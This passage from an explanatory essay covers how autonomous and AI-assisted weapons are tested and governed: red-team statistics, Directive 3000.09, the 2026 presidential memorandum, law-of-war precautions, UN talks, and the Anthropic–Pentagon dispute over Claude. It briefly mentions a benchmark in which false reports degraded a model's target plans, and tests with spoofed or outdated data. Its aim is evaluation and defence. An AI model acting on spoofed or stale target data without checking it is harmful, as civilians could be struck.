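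Eight attempts were enough to discredit the detector, because if it could catch even a third of such approaches, it would have had only about a 4% chance of missing all eight. Showing that a system is safe takes far more trials. A red team that fails eight times may not have thought of an approach that would work.

Red teams can also test the people who check a machine's output. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover teams from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Ordinary passengers almost never carry bombs, so years of routine screening had provided little evidence of how often the screeners would miss one.

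A headquarters could do the same by planting 20 wrong records in a training copy of its target database. If reviewers caught 12, their estimated success rate would be 60%, give or take about 20 percentage points. The planted records would have to resemble real errors, such as a school placed beside a naval base rather than in the middle of the sea, where reviewers would spot it too easily.

Testing has to continue after deployment, because both the surroundings and the software change. Suppose a recognition model flagged 5% of pictures as unfamiliar in trials but flags 15 of the first 100 in a new country. That is more than four standard deviations above the expected number, so the model probably needs new tests there. Tracking the rate of flags is a form of monitoring, as the Gettysburg's logbook was. It doesn't require anyone to know what the pictures show, but someone has to act on the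 warnings.

### The Pentagon's directive

The main US policy on these tests is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires tests to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes feasible countermeasures. The 2012 version used the word "ensure", and Scharre (2023) considers the new wording softer. The new wording is also more realistic, since no number of successful trials can rule out a failure. But the directive does not define how much confidence is sufficient, so a commander could read it as allowing a failure rate of 1% or of 0.01%.

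The directive defines failure broadly, including human error, poor communications, software mistakes, jamming, spoofing, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Its aim is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, rather than to avoid all risk by never attacking. Chow's rule involves the same trade-off but requires someone to put a number on each kind of harm.

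The directive also requires a weapon to stop or ask an operator before continuing if it cannot complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, which is a form of abstention. Designers could treat doubtful data as one of those limits, but the text does not explicitly require it.

Stale records fit less well into these rules. A missile that hits the coordinates it received has worked as its designers intended, even if the building is now a school. Whether that counts as a failure or an "unintended engagement" depends on whether the commander intended to hit that building or only a military facility. The directive also covers only weapons, so it probably doesn't apply to a planning program such as Maven. For weapons that need senior approval, its most relevant safeguard is a requirement to monitor changes in their data inputs and surroundings once they are in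 use.

Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before its first operational use. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures can require a new review. Weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this review if an operator supervises them and they attack only objects, not people. The exemption probably covers the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis, though the testing rules still apply to them.

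In an urgent case, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review. The 2026 defence act has a section on notification of these waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. Outsiders still have little way to judge how strict the reviews are. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on reviews of any particular weapon.

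### New instructions in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for adopting AI faster and removing unnecessary barriers to its use. It also requires testing and gives officials 120 days to submit standard test methods for review.

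The memorandum defines reliability as performing without failure "under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including ones the system was not designed for. A series of 300 trials in a desert measures a system's reliability there, but learning much about its robustness requires fault injection, red teams and trials in unfamiliar places.

The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says the new text describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. The doctrine says the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems, but warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's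 AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing the present, so this does not necessarily contradict the doctrine, which concerns the future.

Congress may limit how far the Pentagon can change its own policy. A Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The requirement would strengthen an existing principle but would not set a failure rate or a test for bad data.

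### What the law of war calls feasible

International law addresses the problem by placing duties on people. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, though the Pentagon's law-of-war manual also requires feasible precautions.

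Many countries interpret "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. A crew with 40 seconds to respond to a missile can do less checking than planners with three days to study a building. But planners can't reasonably call a check impossible just because their software doesn't perform it. If an analyst could compare the target with a recent picture in ten minutes, that comparison is more necessary when the software can't recognise an out-of-date record.

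If staff have to approve 1,000 fixed targets in a few days, checking each one carefully may look infeasible. A commander could argue that a fast first strike saves his own troops, which is a legitimate military consideration. But he may be able to postpone the doubtful targets, in which case the shortage of time is partly his own choice.

The duty to cancel an attack does little good if nobody can learn that the target has changed. A missile flying to fixed coordinates may be unable to recognise a playground, and its operators may receive no new pictures after launch. Article 52 of the same protocol requires people to presume that a school is not in military use if there is doubt. But that doubt may never arise if an outdated label marks the school as a military site and shows no uncertainty. Most of the protection therefore has to come from verifying the target before launch.

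Lawyers treated wrong target data very differently in two cases from the late 1990s. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal wrote that commanders must have an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets. But it recommended against investigating the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, because the aircrew had been given the wrong target and senior leaders had relied on another agency's information.

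The second case concerned a state's liability rather than personal guilt. In June 1998, Eritrean aircraft bombed a neighbourhood around a school in the Ethiopian town of Mekele, killing 53 civilians. Eritrea said it had been aiming at the airport. In 2004 an arbitration commission found Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions. The commission thought the computers of two aircraft might have held the same wrong target data, and it noted that the programmers and pilots were inexperienced. Bad data may therefore protect an individual from prosecution without excusing a state that failed to check the data.

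### Reliability in the UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. In 2019 their expert group adopted guiding principles that call for risk assessments during design and testing. Under these principles, countries should also consider safeguards against hacking and "data spoofing" when they develop or buy such weapons. The principles are not legally binding and set no required level of reliability.

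By 2021 the group had listed reliability and predictability among the characteristics it needed to consider, according to Spazian and colleagues. They argue that predictability has no fixed measure because it depends on the surroundings and on how well users understand the system. A treaty that demanded 99% reliability would therefore mean little unless it also specified the conditions. Requiring certain tests, such as trials with spoofed positions or outdated records, might be more practical, but armed forces would be reluctant to reveal the results to their enemies.

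In 2023, governments asked the group to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the convention's review conference in 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. Even a successful report would only be a basis for negotiation, and countries would still have to agree on how to verify each other's tests.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon also clashed with one of its suppliers, Anthropic, over reliability. Anthropic refused to drop restrictions on using its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth then had the company designated a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. The Pentagon had never given an American company that label before. It kept using Claude during a planned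 six-month withdrawal.

In a public statement in February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove important for national defence, but argued that current frontier models were not reliable enough to run them. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving their reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied publicly that the department did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but insisted that it should be able to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

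Going by these statements, neither side wanted Claude to run a fully autonomous weapon then, but they disagreed about who should decide when a model is reliable enough. Anthropic knows more about how Claude fails, while the Pentagon knows more about the missions, the enemy and the other safeguards. Each also has its own interests. Anthropic could lose public trust after an accident, and the Pentagon doesn't want a supplier to limit its operations.

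Neither statement gives an error rate for Claude in choosing targets. WARBENCH supports some caution, because its false reports made Claude's plans much worse, but it tested written plans, not weapons. Commercial models also change every few months, so a thorough test of one version would be only partial evidence about the next.

The June memorandum favours the government's view of who should decide. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or block an AI system on which American forces depend, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), takes this to mean AI companies that want to limit government use of their products. By early October a US appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, according to a headline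 on the page of C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The legality of the blacklisting does not show how often Claude would choose a wrong target.

### The cost of waiting

Demanding tests take time, and troops keep using older and possibly worse methods while they wait. Hegseth has complained that war is changing faster than the process that supports it, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. On 30 September he announced a new command for autonomous warfare. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes his accompanying memorandum, which orders a trial of a purchasing process that emphasises rapid testing and use.

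In a June letter to Hegseth, US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that weakening the safeguards and reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that the United States could lose access to bases in allied countries after such an incident. That possibility gives an enemy a reason to trigger one deliberately. The rule of three does not protect against this, because an enemy would choose conditions that the trials left out. Browne and Bailey also accept that thorough testing slows deployment, but they think the delay is worthwhile given the possible consequences of a failure in combat.

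An example shows when each side is right. Suppose crews now attack the wrong target 2% of the time, and new software would lower this to 1%. At 100 attacks a month, each month of delay means one more attack on a wrong target. But the software has a 10% chance of containing a hidden flaw that makes it wrong 20% of the time. The commander can test it for six months, which would reveal the flaw, or use it at once and withdraw it if the flaw appears in service.

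| Choice | Expected wrong attacks over two years |
|---|---|
| Test for six months first | About 32 |
| Use at once, with any flaw found after one month | About 28 |
| Use at once, with any flaw found after three months | About 32 |
| Use at once, with any flaw found after six months | About 37 |

Thorough testing before deployment is most valuable for errors that people would be slow to notice in service. People notice at once if the software shoots down a friendly jet, but they may take months to recognise that it keeps mistaking farm vehicles for military trucks in a place that investigators can't reach.

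The commander can avoid part of the delay by running the new software alongside the existing methods without letting it control a weapon or advise the crew. Analysts can then compare its choices with the crew's and investigate the differences. This tests the software in real conditions on every mission without its mistakes killing anyone. But it can't show how much less careful the crew's checks will be once they rely on the software.
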